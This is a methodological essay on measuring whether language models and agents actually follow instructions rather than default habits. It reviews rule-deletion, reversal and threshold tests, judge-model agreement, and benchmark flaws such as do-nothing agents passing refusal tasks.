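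One answer per question can be enough to estimate an overall average. In the example with 100 questions, about 30 of the single answers would contain headings, which is close to the true average default rate of 30%. The error appears only when the evaluator selects questions because their single answer lacked headings.

Repeated runs are practical in a benchmark of this kind. Collecting five unprompted answers to each of the 910 questions would take 4,550 runs per model, fewer than the 5,000 scored runs.

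If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can calculate the default rate exactly for very short answers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) wrote 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use that word. Rana read the probability of the forbidden word directly from the model's output, both with and without the ban. This removes sampling error from the baseline, but it isn't practical for a behaviour like using headings, which a model can do in countless ways.

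### A rule that matches the default can still change the answer

Rules that match a model's unprompted answer are easy to pass, but adding them could still make the model worse at the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave models mathematics problems, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and programming tasks, and kept only the tasks that each model solved. From each successful answer, they derived five rules about its length, keywords, style, method and structure, then ran the task again with those rules added. They checked 200 of the rules by hand and found that 195 were consistent with the original answer.

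SUSTAINSCORE is the share of these tasks that the model still solves. If the rules made no difference and the runs were perfectly repeatable, it would be 100%. All 21 models scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the highest average at 91.4%, with 96.7% on mathematics, 85.0% on multi-step questions and 92.6% on code. GPT-4.1 mini retained only 50.8% of its successes on code, although it scored 90.9% on IFEval.

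Some of this loss would have happened without the rules. To control for length, Qi and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with rules, and tested six of the models on them. On average, the models lost 5.4% of their successes on the longer paraphrases and 10.6% when given the rules. The first loss is about half the size of the second, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. It could come from the extra length, from mistakes in paraphrasing, or from selecting tasks that the model had solved once, since some of those successes were lucky. The rules themselves seem to account for about 5 percentage points of the loss on mathematics. The losses were usually larger on the other two kinds of task, but the team did not run this control on them.

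One failure shows how a matching rule can cause harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function called `are_intervals_intersecting`. One rule derived from its earlier answer was that function or variable names should include the word "close", so the model renamed the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. The logic was correct, but the function no longer had the required name. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added them up to 86 instead of 122. That error is harder to blame on any particular rule.

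Checking only whether models followed the rules would miss most of this damage. When Qi and colleagues required answers to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords, eight models satisfied the keyword rules more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems they had previously solved.

*The Format Tax* (2026) also found that formatting requests can affect accuracy. It compared 72 combinations of model, task and output format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt requested the format but no software forced the model to produce it. But these formats probably differed from what the models would have written by default, so this is weaker evidence about rules that match a model's default.

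A rule that matches what the model would have done anyway can also make the model less likely to comply. In Rana's experiment, the forbidden word had a probability below 20% without the ban on 1,004 prompts, so the ban mostly matched the model's default behavior. With the ban, the model's most likely answer avoided the word on 942 of these prompts, where the ban had lowered the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points. The model used the word on the other 62, where the ban had raised its probability by an average of 41 points. These changes nearly cancel out across all 1,004 prompts. Where the word's probability was at least 80% without the ban, the ban lowered it by about 56 points on average.

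This evidence comes from one small model from 2024, and default-matching rules may backfire less often on newer models. Still, if such a rule has no average effect on its own check, an evaluator should look for individual prompts where it backfires, and compare task success with and without it, before concluding that it does nothing.

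## Changing or reversing the rule instead of deleting it

Deleting a rule shows whether its presence makes a difference, but not whether the model responds to its content. A model might become stricter whenever its prompt contains a regulation, whatever the subject. Deleting the regulation would then change the model's answers, even though the model had not applied it. To test for this, an evaluator can keep the rule in the prompt but change what it requires.

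### One case with every version of the rule

In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to pick the action that a written policy requires, such as releasing or denying a payment. The table adapts one of their cases. In every row except the last, the request arrives two days after the deadline.

| Version | Rule in the prompt | Correct action |
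|---|---|---|
| Original | Deny requests made after the deadline and release the rest. | Deny |
| Unchanged repeat | Same as the original | Deny |
| Reworded | Release a payment only if the request came by the deadline. | Deny |
| Deleted | None | Undefined |
| Swapped | Keep copies of all invoices for seven years. | Undefined |
| Changed threshold | Deny requests made more than five days after the deadline and release the rest. | Release |
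| Reversed | Release requests made after the deadline and deny the rest. | Release |
| Changed facts | Same as the original, but the request came a day before the deadline | Release |

Suppose a model denies the payment under the original deadline rule. If it releases the payment after the evaluator deletes the rule, the rule's presence mattered. If it also releases the payment when the invoice rule replaces the deadline rule, the deadline rule's content mattered, because a different rule in the same place didn't have the same effect.

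Changing a threshold or reversing a rule can show that the model does what the rule requires, because the facts stay the same while the correct action changes from "deny" to "release". Deletion and swapping can't show this because they leave no correct action. Repeating the test unchanged and rewording the rule measure how often the answer changes when it shouldn't.

### Deletion, swapping and negation on the same cases

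In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues tried deleting, swapping and negating the rule in 3,946 cases from 20 domains, including privacy law, finance, cybersecurity and the policies of online platforms. About half of the cases were violations. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a one-word answer on whether each scenario complied with the stated rule.

Deletion left the rule field empty. Swapping replaced the rule with the most common rule from another domain, with the domain chosen at random. Negation changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". Cases whose rule contained neither word were left out of the negation test.

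The metric, Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS), is the share of cases in which the verdict differs from the one the model gave with the original rule. Across all five models, deletion changed 5.3% of verdicts, negation 7.0% and swapping 8.2%. The last three columns of the table cover only the cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it.

| Model | Deletion | Swapping | Negation | Right with rule, wrong without | Swapping, these cases | Negation, these cases |
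|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 132 | 78% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 187 | 73% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 120 | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 94 | 74% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 49 | 100% | 17% |

The accuracy of the four general-purpose models stayed near 90% after deletion. Their verdicts matched the original labels in 83% to 90% of cases after swapping and 80% to 90% after negation. These two ranges don't really measure accuracy, because the labels are based on the original rules. A model that correctly changed its verdict when the rule changed would score lower.

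All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond more to the rule.

### How many verdicts the scenario already settles

The small loss of accuracy after deleting the rule suggests that a model can reach the correct verdict in many scenarios without it. For example, if a scenario describes a hospital that sold patient records without consent, a model hardly needs the text of the law to answer "non-compliant".

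Easy cases are a weaker explanation for the swapping results. The hospital has not broken an unrelated rule about online teaching, so a model that took the question literally would often switch to "compliant". Since half of the cases were violations, we would expect many more changes than the 8% to 12% that the general-purpose models made. The models may have answered a question about compliance in general, or treated the unrelated rule as an obvious mistake. Either way, the rule in the prompt did not determine most of the verdicts.

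The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule (roughly 50 words). If the decisive clause came later, the model never received it. If the only "must" came later, the negated prompt was identical to the original, so the figures for negation are probably too low. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that included the full rule and told the model to copy out the relevant clause before answering. On the cases where no manipulation had changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict, this prompt didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy, and Qwen2.5's fell by 2.8 points. But the two Llama models for which they report a comparable figure were already about 92% accurate on these cases, so they had little room to improve.

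The flip rate also depends on the dataset. Averaged over the three manipulations, Llama 3.3 70B changed 8% of its verdicts in the main experiment, 26% on legal questions from LegalBench and 32% on ContractNLI. Its accuracy on the LegalBench questions was about 50%, so many of those changes may have been from one guess to another. The ContractNLI result is more informative, because the model was right 79% of the time. In that task, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a contract excerpt. The statement took the place of the rule, so without it the model had little to base an answer on.

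### Comparing the flip rate with chance

Sadhu and colleagues compared each model's flip rate with the rate they would expect if its two verdicts on a case were independent. Let p be the share of "compliant" verdicts with the original rule, and q the share with the altered rule. Independent verdicts would differ at this rate:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term covers verdicts that change from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the second covers the opposite change. When about half of the verdicts are "compliant" in both conditions, the formula gives about 50%. The general-purpose models changed only 7% to 9% of their verdicts when all three manipulations were combined, far below their independence rates of 48% to 50%. Llama Guard answered "compliant" so often that its independence rate was only 1.9%, but its actual rate of change was still lower, at 1.3%.

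These comparisons show that a model tends to give the same case the same verdict whichever rule is in the prompt, but they don't show whether the model uses the rule. A model that ignored every rule would change far fewer than 50% of its verdicts, and so would one that applied every rule perfectly to cases where changing the rule rarely affected the correct answer.

To find out how many of the changes are random, an evaluator needs to repeat the prompt with the rule unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues don't report doing this, and they don't report their decoding settings, which determine how the model picks each word. If the models always picked the most likely word, a repeat would nearly always give the same verdict, so almost all of the 5.3% would come from deleting the rule, but some of it would be noise if the models sampled their words at random.

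That noise can be as large as the reported effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) sent identical prompts to five judge models three times at temperature zero, and the verdicts differed in 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs. Sadhu and colleagues ran their models on their own machines, which may have reduced the variation, but measuring by how much would require repeating their prompts.

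### Cases that appeared to need the rule

Each general-purpose model judged 2% to 5% of cases correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts for the general-purpose models and all 49 for Llama Guard. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models track the rule closely in such cases and base most other verdicts on the scenario.

But these cases were selected because deleting the rule had already changed the verdict, and that alone would raise the rate at which swapping the rule changes it. Suppose the rule has no influence, and a model's verdict is a coin toss on 8% of cases and fixed on the rest. Deleting the rule would appear to change 4% of the verdicts. A quarter of the coin-toss cases, or 2% of the total, would be right with the rule and wrong without it. Swapping the rule would appear to change half of the verdicts in this group, compared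 with 4% overall.

The observed rates are well above half, so noise alone is unlikely to explain them. But swapping in an unrelated rule also removes the original, so it should change most verdicts that deletion really changed. The agreement between swapping and deletion suggests that an unrelated rule can't replace the original in these cases, and that the original's content mattered. It does not show that the models applied that content correctly.

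Negation is a closer test of whether they did, and it changed only 33% to 52% of the verdicts it could be applied to in this group. Each general-purpose model had only 31 to 53 such cases, and the 300-character limit may have hidden some of the negated words. Still, the models apparently responded more when the relevant rule was removed than when its obligations were reversed.

The independence rate is no more helpful here. For the general-purpose models, the independence rate for swapping is 67% to 72%, and only Llama 3.1 8B was clearly above it. But the rate is this high because most verdicts in the group were the same under the original rule and most were the opposite under the unrelated rule. The formula treats these totals as given, even though changing the rule may have caused the shift between them.

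Only six cases were in the group for all four general-purpose models. That is more than chance would produce, but it suggests that few cases require the rule for every model. A better test would rerun the selected cases with the rule deleted, swapped and unchanged.

### Changing the correct answer

An evaluator can delete only the part of a policy that determines the correct answer, rather than the whole policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave safety classifiers a list of rules and a conversation that violated at least one of them. They then removed the violated rules and kept the others, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

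Qwen3-4B made this change in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers built to apply custom policies, did so in 36%. Yet DynaGuard was the most accurate of the three in a related test on policies in their normal order. It may have learned to recognise harmful conversations without checking which rules were in force.

This test is meaningful only if the first verdict was "unsafe". A model that always answers "safe" would give the correct verdict after the deletion without reading the rules, so the evaluator should report the verdicts from both before and after the deletion.

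Weng and colleagues instead changed how strict a safety policy was. Their judge models read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, but the lenient one might prohibit only "clear and significant violations" where the strict one prohibited any violation. Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Across five judges, 515 of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe".

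Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. This raised a judge's flip rate by at most 7.6 percentage points compared with an unchanged repeat. Counted separately, the most disruptive type of rewording, which moved the exceptions to the start, raised it by up to 9.1 points. They say the judges responded about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their figures show a much larger response to the change of threshold.

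A model can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many or too few. Human annotators labelled the cases under both a strict and a lenient standard, and in half of the main sample the two labels were the same. If the 200 cases in the threshold test had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141, so it probably became too lenient on some clear violations, although the annotators' standards may not have matched the two policies exactly.

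A model may also respond differently depending on whether the rule becomes more permissive or more restrictive. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models whether a platform should remove or allow posts, first without a policy and then with a more permissive or more restrictive one. On medical claims, the permissive policy changed 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's "remove" decisions to "allow", while the restrictive policy changed only 10% of its "allow" decisions to "remove". Barreto and colleagues attribute the low figure to resistance from the model's earlier training.

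Part of this result may be correct behaviour, because the restrictive policy still permitted claims with mainstream scientific support, so many of the "allow" decisions should have stayed the same. Barreto and colleagues say they scored only cases where the policy conflicted with the model's default, but they counted every default "allow" as a conflict with the restrictive policy and every default "remove" as a conflict with the permissive one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing down the correct answer to each case under every version of the rule before running the test.

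### Setting the instruction against a habit

Some tests use instructions that conflict with what models learned to do in training. *Inverse IFEval*, the 2025 benchmark of reversed conventions, has eight types of instruction. In one, the model receives several easy questions and must answer a certain number of them wrongly. On the English version of this task, o3-mini scored 94%, GPT-4.1 scored 31% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero.

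Models that reasoned before answering generally did better on the benchmark. On the English questions, Qwen3-235B scored 54% with reasoning and 40% without it. Reasoning may have helped the model resist a habit, but it also helps a model plan which questions to get wrong. The benchmark doesn't include the same questions with ordinary instructions, so it can't separate these explanations.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, made that comparison with Qwen3.5 models of five sizes. They paired the same questions with either a normal instruction or a conflicting one. Under the conflicting instructions, the model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum.

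The table shows how often the models chose the correct option on a reading test for middle-school students. The last column, which is not in the original results, is the second column minus the third.

| Model size (parameters) | Told to answer correctly | Told to answer incorrectly | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 80.6% | 0.5 |
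| 4 billion | 90.6% | 74.9% | 15.7 |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 24.6% | 68.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.3% | 90.8 |

The two smallest models answered almost the same way whether the prompt asked for a correct or an incorrect answer, so their high scores under the normal instruction depended very little on which one it asked for.

Farajidizaji and Raina's main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, counts only questions that the model answered correctly under the normal instruction. It is the share of these that the model still answered correctly when told not to. Without this restriction, a model could appear to obey because it didn't know the answer. On the reading test, the rate fell from 96% for the smallest model to 4% for the largest.

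A low failure rate doesn't always mean that the model obeyed. In the sums, any number except the original answer avoids a failure, even if it isn't twice that answer, so an evaluator should check for the doubled number directly. The failure rate can also be based on very few questions. On one set of 180 sums, the 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 under the normal instruction, so its failure rate of 22% is weak evidence.

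Larger models did not always do better. On the same sums, the 9-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of 5%, while the 27-billion-parameter model, which normally solved 97% of them, had a failure rate of 18%. The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the 9-billion-parameter model had to reverse the sentiment of financial news, its failure rate averaged 57% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so a test with only one wording could have shown that the model nearly always obeyed or hardly ever did.

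### Robots that perform the task they were trained on

Habits can be even stronger in models that control robots. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF from the simulated scenes of an earlier benchmark, LIBERO. They took robot models that had learned particular tasks in these scenes and gave them a different task that was possible in the same scene, such as picking up another object.

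One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the task from its training in 78.6%. The most successful of the three main models, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% and the task from its training in 60.9%.

The ordinary benchmark had not revealed this problem. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% of attempts with instructions, but also in 69% without any. Where several trained tasks shared one scene, its success rate without instructions fell to 10%. The model could apparently work out most tasks from the picture alone. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *CAST* that a robot model can learn to ignore language if the scene already predicts the right action during training.

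A robot might also fail at a new task because it lacks the skill. To test this, Fang and colleagues kept the new instructions but removed the object that the robot had learned to handle. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40% on one group of tasks, so the object's presence had caused at least some of the failures. But removing it also simplified the scene, so habit may not explain all of the improvement. The remaining failures may come from a lack of skill or from other distractions.

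### Why changing the facts is not enough

An evaluator could change the facts of a case instead of the rule, and check that the model's answer changes too. Rajput and colleagues trained their model on pairs of cases like this. In one pair, the policy in both cases is to release a payment unless the request is late, but the request is late in only one of them. The model got both cases right in 30% of 150 test pairs before this training and in 98.7% afterwards.

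This shows that the model's answer depends on the relevant fact, but it may not depend on the policy. A model that always denies late requests would get both cases right even if the evaluator deleted the policy. It would fail only if the evaluator changed the policy, for example to require approval of late requests.

Rajput and colleagues therefore decline to call their result rule-following. They say the decisive test would change only the rule while keeping the facts and possible actions the same, with deleted and shuffled rules for comparison, but they have not run it. Their model handled new wordings and some new types of rule, so it had learned more than a few memorised phrases. But on 36 short questions with real rules written by people, it scored 50% both before and after the training. Real rules differ from the training examples in many ways, so the score doesn't prove that the model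 had learned to answer without using the policy.

### What a reversed rule can establish

A reversed rule may be harder or stranger than the original. Returning twice the answer to a sum, for example, takes an extra step. A rule that a hospital "must not" tell patients about a data breach looks like a typo, and a sensible model might follow the version it thinks was intended. A model could therefore fail a reversed rule out of habit, lack of skill or reasonable doubt about what the user wants. *Inverse IFEval* doesn't claim that its instructions are useful in practice, and compares them to the puzzles in an IQ test. That comparison assumes that success on odd instructions predicts success on ordinary ones, which the benchmark doesn't test.

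Passing both versions is more informative, because a fixed habit can't satisfy two opposite rules. Suppose a coding agent passes "write no documentation file" in 95% of runs and "write a documentation file" in 60%. It leaves out the file in 95% of runs under the ban and 40% under the requirement, so changing the rule shifted its behaviour by 55 percentage points. If a and b are the pass rates for two opposite rules, the shift is:

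a + b − 1

Apart from chance variation, an agent that ignored both rules would have pass rates that add up to 100% and a shift of zero. The same reasoning works for more than two versions if no behaviour can satisfy more than one of them. Liu and colleagues wrote three conflicting versions for each task. GPT-6 Astra's success rates under the three add up to 174%, so a fixed habit can't explain its results.

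The 55-point shift doesn't show how much each rule contributed. If the agent leaves out the file in 95% of runs when the prompt doesn't mention documentation, the ban has no effect and the requirement accounts for the whole shift. If it leaves out the file in only 40% of those runs, the ban accounts for the whole shift. One set of runs with neither rule would serve as the control for both and show the effect of each.

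The evaluator can reduce the strangeness by choosing two equally ordinary versions of the rule. Zhu and colleagues' choice between returning a record's ID as a number or as a string is a good example, because developers use both and neither is much harder to write. When no such pair exists, a changed threshold usually sounds more natural than a negation, though it works only if it changes the correct answer.

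## Checks and judges that reward default behaviour

Every method so far relies on a checker or judge to decide whether a run passes. If the scoring favours what models usually do, a model can score well while following few of its rules. Re-running the task without the rule exposes some of these problems, but a judge that wrongly accepts a model's usual behaviour will accept it both with and without the rule, so the rule will seem to match the default.

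### Scores that depend on which rules are in each group

Benchmarks often break scores down by type of rule. In Harness-IF, agents passed 90.6% of rules that express a preference, such as preferring a compact report, and 76.0% of commands. Huang and colleagues suggest that preferences can match what a model already does, while commands often require a change. Preferences may also be harder to break because they leave the agent some choice. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need the pass rates without the rules. If agents satisfied 85% of the preferences and 30% of the commands without being given them, the rules would have raised the pass rates by about 6 and 46 points. Commands would then have changed the agents' behaviour far more, despite their lower score.

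A breakdown by placement can mislead in the same way. The table shows how often agents followed rules in each placement and the results of a separate pilot, where a lower rank is better.

| Where the rule was | Pass rate | Eligible verdicts | Mean rank in pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3,934 | 3.78 |
| Project file | 79.1% | 11,756 | 2.22 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 11,072 | 4.56 |
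| System prompt | 73.6% | 6,589 | 2.22 |
| User's message | 54.5% | 1,476 | 2.22 |

Coding agents had a lower pass rate on rules in the user's message than on rules placed elsewhere, but this may not mean that they neglect their users. Every rule in the user's message was default-opposed, meaning it went against what the agent would do anyway, while the other places had a mixture, so Huang and colleagues warn against comparing that pass rate with the others.

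But the labels explain only part of the difference. Agents passed about 73% of the opposed rules outside the user's message, as calculated from the published totals. The pass rate for rules in the user's message is 24 points lower than for rules elsewhere, and comparing only opposed rules narrows that gap to about 19 points. The remaining gap may come from which rules were placed in the user's message. The 1,476 verdicts could come from as few as 41 pairings of a rule with an item, so a few hard rules could have lowered the pass rate.

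In the pilot, Huang and colleagues gave agents two contradictory rules in different places and recorded which one they obeyed. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that neither place always had the easier one. The user's message tied for the best rank, and the tool description, which has the highest pass rate in the main results, came second to last. The pilot used nine older builds and only four pairs of rules. It also measured which place's rule agents obey when two rules conflict, not how often they follow a rule that has no competitor. To measure the latter, an evaluator should put the same rule in each place in turn, with nothing contradicting it.

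### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how well such an agent scores on τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests by looking up and changing database records. Some requests are impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. On many of these tasks, an agent passes if the database hasn't changed, even if it never looked at the ticket.

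An agent that returned immediately scored 6.0% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% an agent based on GPT-4o scored on the airline tasks. An agent that output all the data scored 9.6% on retail and 40% on airline, because a few more tasks required only that the reply contain certain text. Requiring several successes in a row would not help, since an inactive agent passes the same tasks every time.

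*TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard, lists 26 runs of 2025 models on these tasks. Thirteen scored below 38%, the score an agent would get by doing nothing, so each of those agents must have failed at least one task it could have passed that way. The best score was 56%, so at least 18 points of it came from tasks that required some action.

Later corrections to the benchmark mostly address other faults. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version with the remaining 26. Its reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and dates in the past. Barres, who led the work on the successor τ²-bench, says τ³-bench was released in March 2026 with task fixes from the community. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* counts more than 75 fixes.

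Correcting the answer keys doesn't stop a do-nothing agent from passing valid refusal tasks, and it can add to the tasks that agent passes. Some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. The corrected key for such a task would be an unchanged database. Evaluators therefore need to run a do-nothing agent on whichever version of the benchmark they use.

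Rule-by-rule scoring has the same weakness. Suppose an item has five rules about a report file and five prohibitions. An agent that does nothing fails the first group and passes the second, scoring 50%. Harness-IF counts only one failure when several follow from the same missing file, which would raise this agent's score to five out of six, or 83%. However, the agents in the main experiment did work on their tasks, and they failed prohibitions and upper limits almost as often (20.8%) as requirements and minimums (23.8%), so they evidently did not pass the prohibitions automatically.

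One way to repair these checks is to require evidence that the agent did the work. A refusal could pass only if the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't grant the request. Similarly, evaluators could score a ban on extra documentation only in runs where the agent attempted the fix, and report how many runs they excluded.

The scoring should also distinguish a deliberate decision not to act from a missing answer. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for drug targets in simulated biobank data, includes a case with no real targets and gives 15 points for naming none. Eight runs earned these points, but six had submitted no file. The scorer treated a missing file as an empty list, although the prompt had warned agents that running out of turns would score nothing.

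Another repair is to measure scores from the trivial baseline. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a missing prediction receives an uninformative fallback answer, and the score on each task is:

(score − baseline) ÷ (maximum − baseline)

This is calculated in the same way as the share of available room closed. With a baseline of 38%, the best airline score of 56% gains 18 of the 62 points above the baseline, or 29%. The formula doesn't show which tasks an agent passed, so it is better to also report results on refusal tasks separately.

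An agent that acts at random can reveal checks that are too easy, even when an inactive agent would fail them. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, used a script that pressed random valid keys. After a first round, the developers tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that the script had passed too easily. In the final version, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions.

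Evaluators shouldn't respond by penalising all inaction. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the opposite fault in tests of web agents, where an agent that declines to act scores zero, the same as one that leaks a user's credit card details.

### What disagreement between judges shows

A judge model may accept an answer because it has the usual form. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found an example in the web benchmark WebArena. The task was to find how long it would take to walk to one place and then drive to another, and the correct total was 63 minutes. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge accepted this answer, which looked complete but added up to 53 minutes.

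Judges could also overlook a rule violation that resembles an ordinary good response. This would matter a lot in Harness-IF, where a judge takes part in about 87% of verdicts. GPT-5.2 was the judge and GPT-5.5 was one of the models it scored, so the two may well share default behaviours.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge mattered by having Claude Opus 4.7 score a sample of 200 verdicts again. Both judges gave a clear label (pass, fail or partial) in 116 cases, and they agreed on 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.163. The formula is:

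kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here chance agreement is about 55%, so the judges agreed on 72 cases, compared with about 63 expected by chance.

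An earlier comparison of 919 verdicts with human labels found 69.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.515. Agreement was only 7 points higher than between the two judges, but kappa was three times as large because chance agreement was lower, at about 36%. The comparison used five votes per verdict instead of the final three, and the original labels no longer exist, so it supports the scores only moderately.

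The verdicts are unstable. Replacing the judge changed the models' pass rates by between -40 and +33 percentage points, although each model had only about ten cases, so a 30-point change is about three verdicts. The 62.1% figure also leaves out disagreements about whether a rule applied at all, which are among the 84 cases without two clear labels.

How often the two judges agree does not show whether either favours default behaviour. They could agree perfectly because both favour it, or disagree often for unrelated reasons. The sample was balanced between default-matching, default-opposed and neutral rules, so it could have shown whether the gap between Acc and AP-Acc depended on the judge. But Huang and colleagues kept only a summary of the second judge's verdicts, which isn't enough to calculate the gap.

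Random errors by a judge, like random errors in the labels, shrink the difference between opposed and other rules, so they can't explain why models do worse on opposed rules. A judge that overlooks habitual violations would also make the difference look smaller, because it would mostly raise the pass rate on opposed rules, the ones that habits break. A judge that rejects compliant answers because they look unusual would make the difference look larger. The pass rate on opposed rules was about the same in the full set as in the verdicts decided by programs alone. This gives no sign of a strong bias either way, but the two sets contain different rules.

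A direct test of whether a judge favours default behaviour needs responses that people have already correctly labelled as following or breaking the instruction. For example, if commit messages must be in the past tense, "Fix login bug" and "Will fix login bug" both break the rule, but only the first is how developers usually write. A judge favours the default if it wrongly passes the usual kind of violation much more often than the unusual kind.

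Judges can do better than Harness-IF's results suggest. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks across simulated services such as email and calendars, and gave judges written criteria for each task. The judges' majority decisions agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of the cases checked. But we don't know what share of those cases were passes, so we can't tell how much agreement to expect by chance.

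### Rules that are easy to count

A benchmark can also favour defaults by leaving out the rules that a program can't check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined what such a benchmark can miss by analysing 17,930 turns of conversation from two studies. In both studies, an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, helped young adults reflect on their careers, but its system prompt was different in each.

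| Share of the agent's replies that | Instruction in study 1 | Study 1 | Instruction in study 2 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had at most two sentences | Avoid long replies | 24% | Write one or two sentences | 72% |
| praised or reassured the user | Don't overdo it | 84% | Don't do it automatically | 52% |
| challenged the user | None | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
| asked several questions at once | Ask one at a time | 39% | None | 42% |

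The agent mostly kept to the two-sentence limit and used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions in study 2. It would have scored well on an automatic benchmark of those two rules. But it hardly ever challenged anyone, and it did so almost equally often whether or not the prompt asked it to. More than half of the participants in study 2 were never challenged in any session.

This comparison resembles a withheld-rule re-run but is much weaker, because the participants and the rest of the prompt also changed. Study 1 recruited students, while study 2 recruited a national sample that was about five years older on average. The prompt's new limit on length may have left less room for challenges, cancelling out an effect of the instruction. To isolate that effect, an evaluator could replay the conversations from study 2 up to a given turn and generate the next reply with and without the instruction.

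Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that could be checked and none about its manner, but the table supports a more limited conclusion. The rule to ask one question at a time is easy to check, yet it seems to have made little difference. Praise, which is a matter of manner, fell by 32 points when the wording became firmer. That may be a substantial effect of the rule, even though an agent that still praises users in half its replies has a poor pass rate.

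Scoring manner is possible but takes more preparation. Nepal and colleagues had two people code 100 of the agent's replies, then compared several judge models' coding with theirs on each type of behaviour. A mid-priced model was good enough for most types but not for recognising challenges, so they used a stronger model for those. The two people agreed on about 93% of replies when coding challenges, but their kappa was only 0.34 because nearly all of that agreement was that a reply contained no challenge, which would often happen by chance.

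They also suggest rewriting such instructions as countable limits, such as at most one phrase of praise per reply. They promise only that failures will be visible, not that agents will follow the new versions better. An agent could meet the limit and still flatter the user, so people should also read a sample of the passing replies.

### Choosing items because a model failed them

Developers can make default behaviour less likely to pass by selecting items that a model gets wrong. For MultiVerse, Yang, Gun and colleagues required a randomly chosen reference model to fail each task without help. In the instruction-following tasks, they intended the model to be capable of the underlying job but fail because of the added instructions.

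This removes tasks where the reference model's default behaviour already satisfies every instruction. But a task stays in if the model breaks just one instruction, so its default may still satisfy the others. Another model may also satisfy the instruction the reference model broke by default, since the filter didn't test that model.

Keeping only the tasks that a reference model fails puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each reliably fail 30 of 100 tasks, with 15 failures in common. If a developer keeps only the 30 tasks that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although both scored 70% on the full set. Choosing the reference model at random for each task spreads the disadvantage over several models, but models that never served as a reference still benefit. The effect is smaller when some of the original failures were bad luck, because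 the reference model will pass some of those tasks on another attempt.

The MultiVerse team also selected tasks that the reference model failed with the instructions in place. This excludes instructions that matched the model's habits, but also those it would have followed against its habits, so the remaining tasks will tend to understate how much instructions change its behaviour. Canaverde and colleagues avoided this problem in SEQUOR by selecting rules based on answers that models wrote without being given the rules. Yang, Gun and colleagues warn that differences between MultiVerse's types of task reflect how the team built them, so the scores can't show the effect of adding instructions to an otherwise identical task.

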